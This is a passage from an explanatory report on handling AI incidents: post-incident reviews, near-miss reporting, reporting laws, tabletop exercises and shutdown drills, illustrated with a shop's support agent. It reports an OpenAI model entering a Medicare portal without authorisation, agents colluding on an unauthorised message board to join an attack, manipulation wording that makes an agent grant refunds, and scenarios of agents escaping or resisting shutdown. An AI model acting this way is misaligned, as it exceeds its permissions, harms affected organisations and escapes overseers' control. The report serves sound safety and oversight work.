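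Overlapping changes made diagnosis harder in all three reviews. OpenAI had combined several improvements in one update, and in each of Anthropic's two incidents, three faults affected different groups of users on different dates. Releasing one change at a time would make causes easier to find but would slow improvements.

If the shop has three changes ready, it can instead switch each one on for a random half of its customers, chosen independently for each change, which creates eight combinations. Comparing everyone who has a change with everyone who doesn't shows that change's average effect, and comparing the eight combinations can reveal changes that do harm only together. The shop should first test the combinations offline, because some may not work at all.

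Only the Claude Code review describes staff using a different version from customers, so it's unclear how common this problem is. Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version. The shop could do the same by giving employees ordinary customer accounts for their own orders.

Engineers had described similar problems before today's language models. Underwood (2021), who worked on machine learning reliability at Google, said in a talk that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents first come to light in public. McGlohon (2021) said the usual causes are not specific to machine learning, and listed badly checked releases, load-balancing problems and unexpected interactions between systems. Anthropic's routing bug involved at least two of these causes.

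### Why published reviews can't give a catch rate

These reviews can't show that tests and canaries rarely work or that users find most faults, because companies mostly publish reviews of failures that users have already noticed. When a test stops a bad version, the company usually has no public complaint to answer and so publishes no review.

Suppose two companies each prepare 100 faulty versions of an AI system a year. One company's checks stop 95 of them and the other's stop 50. If each company publishes reviews of its three worst failures, all six reviews will describe faults that passed every check. A catch rate calculated from these reviews would be zero for both companies, so readers couldn't tell which has the better checks.

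Companies sometimes publish failures they caught early, as OpenAI did when it paused a long-running model during limited internal use. Research papers, such as those on the Toronto kidney model and Nubank's simulated customers, also describe faults caught before release. But companies and researchers both choose what to publish, so these accounts don't show what share of failures the checks caught.

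The reviews are still good evidence of how a check can fail. For example, a test that counts approval is poor at detecting flattery, even if it finds many other faults. A team can look for the same weakness in its own checks without knowing how common it is elsewhere.

### Looking beyond the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models to millions of people, whereas the shop uses another company's model. Businesses like the shop seldom explain their failures in public. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They found only five official responses in which a developer or deployer gave its own account. In all five, the organisation said it intended to learn but didn't explain what it had learned or would do differently. The researchers found no responses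 for incidents in which a business had used another company's language model.

In one hospital case in the database, a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made many more errors than its developer had advertised. Richards and colleagues quote a spokesperson for the developer as saying that customers could adapt the model to their own practice. The statement shows who the developer thought was responsible, but it doesn't help another hospital decide which check to add.

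Larger collections may not avoid the problem of a few hand-picked reviews. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, coded 480 incidents from the same database by how people discovered them. Internal monitoring found 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest.

The 5% figure has the same bias as the reviews. If a company finds and fixes a fault before the press hears of it, the fault probably never enters the database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. They also searched the reports automatically for relevant words, so they could miss monitoring that a journalist hadn't mentioned. The figure describes how the public learns of AI failures and is weak evidence of how often monitoring works.

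*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Many of the cases came from court documents and regulators' files, so the sample favours failures that did enough harm to reach a court. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which most people would not call AI. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence about AI systems in general.

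Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 97 incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies that had deployed AI systems. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while giving wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for comparing texts, but the software that handled customers' questions kept using the old one. The search therefore returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

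The gap between days and minutes is large enough to take seriously, even though the sample isn't representative. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a recorded cause and had either affected users or led to an engineer being called out. This excluded most faults that tests caught before release and all silent failures that nobody noticed. Including the unnoticed failures would probably make the average delay longer.

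### What internal records add

Internal records can include incidents that never became public. In the Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues studied, people reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents. Users were often the ones who reported invalid output from a model. False alarms made up 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 3.8% for the company's other cloud services.

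*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automated monitoring detected about 74% of them. But 115 produced the web's standard code for an internal server error, which software can easily count. The shop can expect its monitors to be good at catching failures like these and much worse at catching a confident wrong answer about a refund.

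Internal monitoring therefore caught between 5% and about 74% of incidents, depending on the collection. Much of the difference probably comes from how each collection gathered incidents and what kinds of failure it covers, so an average would be meaningless. Better evidence is scarce. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still relies on the 38.3% figure, although the data behind it end in February 2024.

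Even Microsoft's records start with incidents, so they leave out faults that tests stopped before release. Testers can measure a catch rate by planting faults, because they then know how many there were. Paul and Nandy built a six-part test system and introduced 23 kinds of fault, running each one 100 times with and without various protections. Checks on the quality of what passed between parts caught 73% of the silent failures.

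That catch rate holds only for faults the researchers had thought of, in a system they had built and for which they had set at least one of the checks' thresholds. Checks on a live service would probably catch a smaller share of faults, and they would also raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The shop can learn more about its own checks by recording every fault it finds, including the ones that never reach a customer. Suppose it finds 40 in a year:

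| Where the shop found the fault | Faults that got this far | Faults found here | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Shadow deployment | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Canary | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Full release, through customers' complaints | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Each check caught about half of the faults that reached it. Replay found more than four times as many faults as the canary, but those totals alone don't justify dropping the canary. The faults that reached the canary had survived two earlier checks, so they were probably harder to find.

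The table leaves out faults that nobody noticed, so the 100% in the last row is misleading and every share is too high by an unknown amount. The shop can get a rough idea of how much by planting a few harmless faults, such as a wrong opening time for an invented store, and counting how many its staff and software find.

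## Reporting incidents and near misses

Planted faults show how many problems the shop's staff can spot, but the shop learns about real ones only if staff report them. A clerk or driver needs a way to report something odd in a couple of minutes. The shop should collect near misses as well as incidents, because a near miss can reveal a weakness before it costs anyone money.

### What counts as a near miss

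Organisations disagree about whether an AI incident has to involve harm. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it actually causes harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The EU's AI Act also limits "serious incidents" to actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares these definitions and treats the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsettled.

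The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare, defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services but did not, because someone prevented it or it never materialised. This definition fits a blocked break-in better than a mistaken refund, because when an agent refunds too much, the service is running and the data may be accurate and private.

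*From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) treats near misses under NIS2 as false positives, meaning alerts that never became incidents. That seems wrong, because a false positive is an alarm with no fault behind it, and a near miss involves a real fault that could do damage next time.

A support agent also makes small mistakes all day. If 1% of the shop's conversations contain a mistake that could have led to a wrong refund, there are 1,000 possible near misses a day. At five minutes a report, staff would spend 83 hours a day writing them up.

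Regulators of dangerous industries reduce the guesswork by listing specific events that must be reported. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives examples from the United States. A nuclear plant must report any event that sets off its emergency core cooling. In 2024, one operator reported that a containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming. Airlines must report an in-flight fire even if nobody is hurt.

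The shop could ask staff to report whenever:

- a person or plain luck stops a wrong payment or a data leak that the automatic checks had let through
- a hard limit stops the agent, such as the cap of 250 refunds an hour
- a safeguard is broken or switched off, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime
- the agent does something that worries them and that they have not seen before.

Software can count the remaining slips and add up what they cost. Even an extra 20 cents on each of 2,160 refunds a day would cost the shop about $158,000 a year.

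### From a stopped refund to a lower ceiling

Suppose a customer orders four chairs at $120 each and one arrives with a broken leg. The agent agrees to refund one chair but submits a refund of $480, the price of the whole order. Refunds wait an hour before the money leaves. A payments clerk who has opened the order for another reason notices the amount and cancels it. She then fills in a short form:

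| Question | The clerk's answer |
|---|---|
| What did you see? | A $480 refund for one broken chair that cost $120 |
| Which refund or conversation was it? | The refund number; software adds the time and the versions in use |
| What stopped it? | I happened to open the order |
| Could it still be happening? | Unknown |
| Do you have a guess about the cause? (optional) | The agent may have misread the order |

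*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* includes a longer template for reports to an outside body, and two of its ideas suit the shop. The person reporting marks details such as dates as known, estimated or unknown, and describes what the system did separately from why it might have done it. The clerk can then report at once, without investigating first. If she suspects that harm is continuing, she should switch off the refund tool before filling in the form.

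One named person reads every report within a working day and sorts it by what the fault could cause next. Continuing or irreversible harm triggers the failure plan immediately. A report of a new fault, or one that got past every automatic check, goes to an engineer that week. A report of a known fault is added to a count and linked to the earlier reports.

In this case, an engineer searches the ledger for full refunds on orders where the customer complained about only one item. There are 36 in the past 30 days, with an average overpayment of $140, so the shop has lost about $5,000. The clerk's near miss was the first case anyone had caught. The other checks were unlikely to find the error, because one or two excessive refunds a day don't affect the hourly count, and a random sample of 50 refunds a day would include one only about every five weeks.

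The clerk's guess was wrong. The agent had left the amount blank, and the refund function had filled in the order total. Earlier simulations missed this because the mocked refund tool accepted a blank amount and replied that all was well. The team makes three changes:

1. It writes 20 test conversations about orders with several items, one of them damaged, and runs them against a test copy of the payments system. A test passes only if the right amount appears in the ledger. The team first runs the tests on the faulty version, because a test that the faulty version passes can't detect the fault.
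2. It changes the refund function to reject a blank amount.
3. It lowers the largest refund that the agent can issue without approval from $500 to $150.

If 6% of refunds are above $150, staff must approve about 130 a day, which takes a little over four hours at two minutes each. Lowering the ceiling to $100 would stop more mistakes, but if 20% of refunds are above $100, approvals would take more than 14 hours a day.

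The new tests check for this one fault, much like the tests OpenAI built from the failures of its long-running model. The ceiling also limits the damage from faults nobody has found yet, but it lets smaller overpayments through, such as $120 for a $30 lamp. The team should set a date to review the ceiling, since a temporary limit can easily become permanent.

The clerk should get a reply within two days telling her what the search found, and another when the changes are live. If the shop decides not to act on a report, it should explain why. Staff who never hear back may reasonably conclude the form is a waste of time.

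### How aviation earns its reports

Reporting is harder when the mistake is your own. Pilots risk penalties from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), yet they can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The system grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. A United Airlines crew told their company about a problem during a night approach, and United warned its own pilots. AVweb's *ASRS* explains that airlines had no way to share such warnings, so TWA never learned of the problem, with fatal results.

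ASRS encourages people to report in three ways:

- **A neutral recipient.** The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because NASA had no regulatory or enforcement authority over aviation, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. The FAA funds the system's work, but NASA pays for its director to protect its independence, according to slides from NASA (2017).
- **Confidentiality.** NASA removes identifying details from the reports and analyses them.
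- **Limited immunity.** The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if it was inadvertent and the reporter has had no finding of a violation in the previous five years, among other conditions. Accidents and crimes are outside the scheme, and NASA forwards any such reports to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached.

AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, describes a bureaucratic battle over immunity. It also notes that legislation named NASA as the recipient of reports, which gave pilots more assurance than a promise to use an unnamed third party.

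Airlines also have their own reporting schemes. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 programmes at 262 operators, covering mechanics, flight attendants and ramp workers as well as pilots. Each is a partnership between the FAA and the company, usually with a third party such as a trade union. Participation is wide, but these counts don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

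According to NASA's slides, ASRS is a way to detect weak signals and form hypotheses, and is not a system for enforcement or whistleblowing. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean more faults or more trust. The shop should therefore never reward a department for filing fewer reports.

The shop can copy much of this on a small scale. Staff can report to someone who has no say over their pay, and that person can remove names before passing the reports on. The shop can also promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, but exclude deliberate acts such as sending refunds to a friend. In a small team, colleagues can often work out who wrote a report, so the promise matters more than removing names.

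AI companies meet only some of these conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* examined the public safety policies of 11 developers. Six clearly described channels for reporting problems, and four clearly described ways for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Anthropic and xAI let employees anonymously report concerns that the company has broken its own safety rules, whereas pilots can use ASRS to report their own mistakes. No waiver of penalties like the FAA's appears in the survey, although companies may do more in practice than their published policies describe.

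The industry also has no recipient for reports as independent as NASA. The nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, under legal arrangements that protect their intellectual property. The agreement is useful for serious risks, but it leaves out most ordinary faults, and the companies that receive the information are competitors of the company that shares it.

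### Telling people outside the organisation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps companies learn from each other. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering.

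The shop is sharing information when it warns another retailer about blank refund amounts, and reporting an incident when it tells a regulator about a leaked address. Someone still has to switch off the tool, because neither step stops the agent from paying the next wrong refund. The Forum similarly notes that governments may require reports without having the staff to act on them.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from it. Several reports may describe one event, and editors match them by hand, which gets harder as the collection grows. The shop could search the database for failures in customer service and turn them into test conversations. It will probably find few near misses there, because journalists rarely hear about them.

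Legal duties to report AI incidents mostly concern large developers and severe harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes these duties as of mid-2026. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident listed in the law involve actual harm, but one is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News in October 2026.

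The EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These deadlines apply to high-risk systems, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The deadlines will probably cover little before then.

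Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have similar deadlines for a first report, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It found none from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have published some since.

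Under NIS2, organisations must send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Reports of near misses are voluntary.

None of these laws is likely to cover a wrong refund at the shop. A leaked address could trigger duties under data-protection law, so the shop should ask a lawyer about that while writing the failure plan.

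### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that was looking up public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and on OpenAI's account, gives these dates:

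| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model accesses the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
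| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

More than two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have cut the total to about 59 days, so finding the access sooner would have saved more time than reporting it sooner. The government asked its first question 11 days after reading the email. A general inbox was a poor place to send such a warning, so the shop's failure plan should list a named contact at each company whose systems the agent can reach.

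Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company will now notify those affected even before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. The lesson, he says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, is that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

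The Frontier Model Forum warns that early reports will be unreliable if a deadline is set as though the company has already found the root cause. This concern is reasonable, and reporting in steps, as NIS2 requires, addresses it. The company can give the time, the system affected and a phone number in the first notice, and report the cause later.

### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have the most reason to hide the events that others most need to know about. Ortega proposes requiring developers of frontier models to tell a government agency within 24 hours about any event, including a near miss, that weakens a claim in their "national security case", the document in which they argue that a model is safe to release. Ortega acknowledges that this would give companies an incentive to make fewer claims, and suggests that the agency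 review each document before release.

His evidence is that American rules for nuclear power, aviation and some biological research already require reports of events that did no harm. This shows that such rules are workable in those industries, but not how many accidents they prevented or whether they would work for systems that make mistakes thousands of times a day.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that overly broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that important ones would be hard to find, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. It gives no figures for this, and its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports. Ruohonen and colleagues also favour voluntary reporting, because most security alerts are false and handling them is expensive. This argument applies less to reports made by people, because a clerk who reports a wrong refund has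 already checked it, while a monitoring program can produce thousands of alerts that no one has looked at.

Software can help with some of the sorting when there are many reports. Russo and colleagues trained a program to match new reports to known incidents. Using the full description as well as the title improved its ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Such a program can group reports of the same event, but it doesn't identify the most dangerous event.

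The number of reports depends mainly on what companies are required to report. Suppose 1,000 companies each report 20 near misses a day. If an official takes ten minutes to read each report, the agency needs about 417 officials to keep up. If each company reports only one serious case a month, one official can read them all.

Aviation already divides reporting this way. Airlines must report a short list of serious events, such as fires in flight, while ASRS takes voluntary reports of lesser problems and protects the people who send them. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, even if it does no damage, and leave stopped refunds to voluntary reporting. California's definition would probably not have covered the Medicare access, which caused no known injury and, according to the published accounts, did not involve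 deceiving OpenAI.

A mandatory reporting rule would also need to require companies to look for such events. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an event, a company that never searches its old logs will have nothing to report.

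## Tabletop exercises and live drills

In the Medicare case, the agency took 11 days after reading OpenAI's warning to ask for details. An organisation can look for delays like this in advance with a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which the people responsible work through an invented incident as it unfolds. For example, the facilitator can give them an invented warning and ask what they would do with it. In a walk-through, staff follow a written procedure line by line without changing anything. In a live drill, they actually roll back, cut off a tool or work without the system.

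| Type | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Two people who each expect the other to decide; a task that nobody owns; information that nobody can get | Whether the switches and logins work, or how long they take |
| Walk-through | Wrong phone numbers, missing permissions, steps in the wrong order | What happens to live traffic when someone carries out the steps |
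| Live drill | Real times, growing queues, half-finished refunds | How people would handle a fault they don't understand, if they know in advance what the drill will ask of them |

In a tabletop exercise, a clerk can say "I'd switch off refunds" and the discussion moves on. In a walk-through, she has to find the page with the switch, and in a live drill, the team may learn that the agent keeps issuing refunds for eight minutes after she uses it. A tabletop exercise is therefore a good way to test whether a team can decide what to do, though it gives little indication of how fast the team can act. It makes sense to start with one because it takes little staff time, about 12 hours in total for eight people meeting for 90 minutes.

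### Running a tabletop exercise

1. Choose one aim. "Practise incident response" is too vague to test. "Find out whether the night shift will stop refunds without calling a manager" has an answer.
2. Invite the people named in the failure plan and some of their deputies. A facilitator runs the exercise and a recorder takes notes, and neither of them plays a part.
3. Write the scenario. A near miss or another company's incident review is a good starting point. An engineer should check that the system could really fail that way, because participants stop taking an impossible story seriously.
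4. Prepare new information to release at fixed times, with each piece forcing a decision. Hold some facts back until somebody asks for them.
5. Record every decision, who made it, when, and what they knew at the time.
6. Review the exercise immediately, while people remember why they hesitated.
7. Give each repair an owner and a date, and schedule another exercise to test it.

CoSN (2025), an American association for people who run technology in schools, also recommends ending with a review, and with a summary for everyone who took part. Its review questions include whether roles were clear, whether the response matched the plan, and what surprised people. The last question is useful because a surprise usually points to an unchecked assumption in the plan.

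A company that has never run an exercise can borrow materials. A workshop at SeaGL (2025), a free-software conference, taught people with no experience of AI or incident response to run an exercise using an AI-themed expansion of the card game Backdoors and Breaches. Generic cards will not include the shop's refund tool, so the shop would soon want its own scenario.

### Ninety minutes with the support agent

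The shop's exercise tests whether staff will act when no alarm has sounded. The participants are the payments manager and her deputy, the engineer on call, two support employees, a press officer and a senior manager. The facilitator takes 10 minutes to explain the rules, runs the scenario in real time for an hour, and leaves 20 minutes for the review.

| Minute | New information | A good response | A poor response |
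|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refunds have risen by 2% a day for ten days. The dashboards for errors, response times and customer ratings look normal. | Someone takes charge and asks what the daily check of refunds has found. | The group waits, because no trigger in the plan has been reached. |
| 25 | A journalist calls. Customers are sharing a message that always gets them a refund, and she will publish in 45 minutes. | Someone switches off the refund tool. The press officer says the shop is investigating and gives a time for the next answer. | Someone tells the journalist that there is no problem. |
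| 40 | The supplier says it has not changed the model. The payments manager's phone is now off. | Her deputy takes over. An engineer checks the fixed test prompts, and refunds stay off in the meantime. | The group treats the denial as proof that the agent is fine, or spends ten minutes arguing about it. |
| 55 | The engineer tries to restore last month's version, but the supplier has retired the model it ran on. | The agent goes on answering questions, staff process refunds, and someone arranges cover for the night. | The group moves the agent, refund tool included, to another supplier's model that nobody has tested. |

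The numbers in the exercise have to fit the shop's real alarms. Ten days of 2% growth raise refunds by 22%, from 2,160 a day to about 2,630, so the hourly count stays well below the alarm threshold of one and a half times the usual figure. Staff normally check 50 random refunds a day, and about nine of the latest 50 would be wrong. If anyone asks about those checks, the facilitator therefore explains that the clerk who does them has been on leave for two weeks and nobody took over. A good team then checks 50 refunds on the spot. Five people can do this in ten minutes, giving the group solid evidence before the journalist calls.

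The facilitator does not reveal the cause until the review. Customers had found wording that made the agent give in, and had shared it with each other. The supplier was telling the truth, and the older version might well have given in to the same wording. Switching off refunds was right whatever the cause, but a group that spent the hour trying to prove the supplier wrong or bring back the old version was working on the wrong problem.

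The recorder can measure:

- minutes from the first report until someone with authority decides whether to stop refunds
- minutes until everyone can name the person in charge
- whether anyone asked about the daily checks before minute 25
- how many statements to the journalist later turned out to be false
- the share of agreed repairs that staff finish on time.

If the decision took 26 minutes, the delay cost about $340, because the extra refunds, at $40 each, were costing about $790 an hour by then. But the shop had already lost about $100,000 over the ten days. In this case, noticing the rise earlier would save far more than practising until the group decides in five minutes. An alarm on the seven-day total, set at 5% above its usual level, would have sounded on the sixth day, after a loss of about $38,000.

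The repairs might read:

- Payments manager, by 8 May: name a deputy for the daily refund checks.
- Engineer on call, by 15 May: add the seven-day alarm.
- Engineer on call, by 29 May: list the date on which the supplier will retire each model, and test the second supplier's model without the refund tool.
- Press officer, by 29 May: write a short statement that the shop can use before it knows the cause.

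The group should repeat the exercise with a different scenario. If it reuses the same one and decides in eight minutes, that may only mean that people remember the ending. The shop should also keep the measurements out of performance reviews, or participants will start to give the answers the plan calls for instead of saying what they would do.

### Live drills

A rollback drill tests people as well as the mechanism, so the engineer on call should do the rollback from the written procedure, without help from whoever built it. Timing starts with an ordinary phone call and stops when the new version has handled its last request. The team also needs a condition for abandoning the drill, such as 60 customers waiting for a refund, and a phrase that means "this is real" in case something else breaks during the drill.

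Quiet hours are safest for a first live drill, but they can hide a staff shortage. Suppose the shop turns off the refund tool for an hour and staff process refunds by hand, at about 100 per person in an eight-hour shift. At night there are 20 refunds an hour, and two people can keep up. During the day there are 125 an hour, which takes ten people. If only six are on shift, the queue grows by about 50 customers every hour. Only a daytime drill or this calculation would show that six people can't keep up through an afternoon.

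A few successful drills don't prove much about a switch either. If it works in all 12 monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Automatic weekly tests on a copy of the system would lower that limit to about 6% after a year without a failure. The shop can then reserve the monthly drills, which disturb customers, for what a copy can't test.

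Agents need one more kind of drill, because an agent may keep working after someone tells it to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece, calls for a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. It recommends running the drill while several agents are working together. It cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. A drill that stops one agent at a time would give little evidence that an organisation could stop a group like that.

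At the shop, the support agent might ask a separate ordering agent to send a replacement lamp just before staff shut the support agent down. The ordering agent would still send the lamp. After a stand-down drill, someone should therefore search the payments ledger, outgoing email and courier bookings for anything that happened after the shutdown.

In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the business would control the switch when a business runs AI inside another company's software. In the same article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all the agents, dividing them into small groups, and giving each an identity whose access staff can revoke.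 This would also make drills easier, because staff could cut off one group and leave the others running.

### Exercises with AI companies and the US government

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. Participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

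A second exercise the same year brought in companies that run critical infrastructure and use AI in their operations. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it tested a draft of a playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents. Testing a draft on the people who will use it is a sensible way to write a plan. CISA published the playbook in January 2025 and has also released its exercise scenarios, so other organisations can adapt them.

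Participants reported rather general lessons. Cisco's representative wrote that the first exercise showed the need for collaboration, trust, regular exercises and good ways to share information. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praised the exercise but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. A group like this can contain a company's customers, competitors and suppliers. Lucas suspected that companies stay quiet because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits, and wanted to ask what information each company lacked and what would persuade the others to provide it. That criticism seems right, since a channel for sharing information does little if every company's lawyers tell it to wait.

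*Deepfake Incident Response*, an exercise In-Q-Tel developed with the law firm Luminos.Law, starts from a fault that can occur without an attacker, which is closer to the shop's situation. Participants play an AI incident response team at an American intelligence agency. Analysts have used an AI tool called FakeFinder to judge whether a politically explosive video is genuine, and a report then arrives that the tool is unreliable. The tool is fictional, but In-Q-Tel found the flaw in one of the real deepfake detectors it tested in 2021, which was six times as likely to call a genuine video fake if the face was East Asian as if it was white.

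*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennen, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2023 session at the National Defense University, which trains military officers and civilian officials. The roles included a data scientist, a senior analyst, a lawyer, a communications officer and a deputy director. The session lasted over 90 minutes, although Brennen's more recent slides describe a 60-minute version.

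As the scenario developed, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent. The officer playing the senior analyst wanted to delay so that people could check the video. She also wanted everyone to blame the tool instead of her analysts, which set her against the data scientist. The deputy director thought that arguing about blame would slow the team down. The group went ahead with the intelligence and turned out to be wrong, and the president's senior adviser sharply rebuked them.

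The analyst later wrote that the participants came from different classes and that not knowing each other had slowed them down. She also concluded that intelligence staff need to understand how their tools are made. These lessons are plausible, but they come from two students' reflections on one session, in an article that the exercise's designer helped to write. The quarrel over blame may be the most useful detail for other organisations, because the shop's engineer and payments manager could easily have the same argument while refunds keep going out.

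### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, writes its scenarios for governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which began in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

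In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after the government has learned that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to deter it from further action, for example near Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so they asked for ways to identify an attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

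In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down particular systems instead of everything, but doubted that the government could do this. They wanted a list of the infrastructure most at risk, arrangements with the companies that run it, and plans written in advance. In one run, someone pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone network, so the officials might not be able to reach anyone. The shop could have a smaller version of this problem if it stores its failure plan on the system that goes down.

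Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled most of the others. The results therefore show what informed people asked for in a two-hour discussion, but not whether it would work. Smith and colleagues plan to give later groups some of the requested capabilities, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly, and see whether they help. That would be a more informative test, though the crisis would still be invented.

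RAND says it has run hundreds of simulations in the series for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover another scenario, "Two Moonshots", in *Infinite Potential*. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on "Viral Uplift" in *Infinite Potential*. The proposals that followed "Viral Uplift" included better biological surveillance and early warning.

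AI companies publish much less about their own exercises. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs preparedness exercises in which teams work through different scenarios. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which relays the Axios report, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are discussing scenarios such as a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. Much of that planning concerns how the public and politicians would react. The article does not cover how quickly anyone could stop the swarm, which would be the most useful information for other companies.

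### Do exercises improve later performance?

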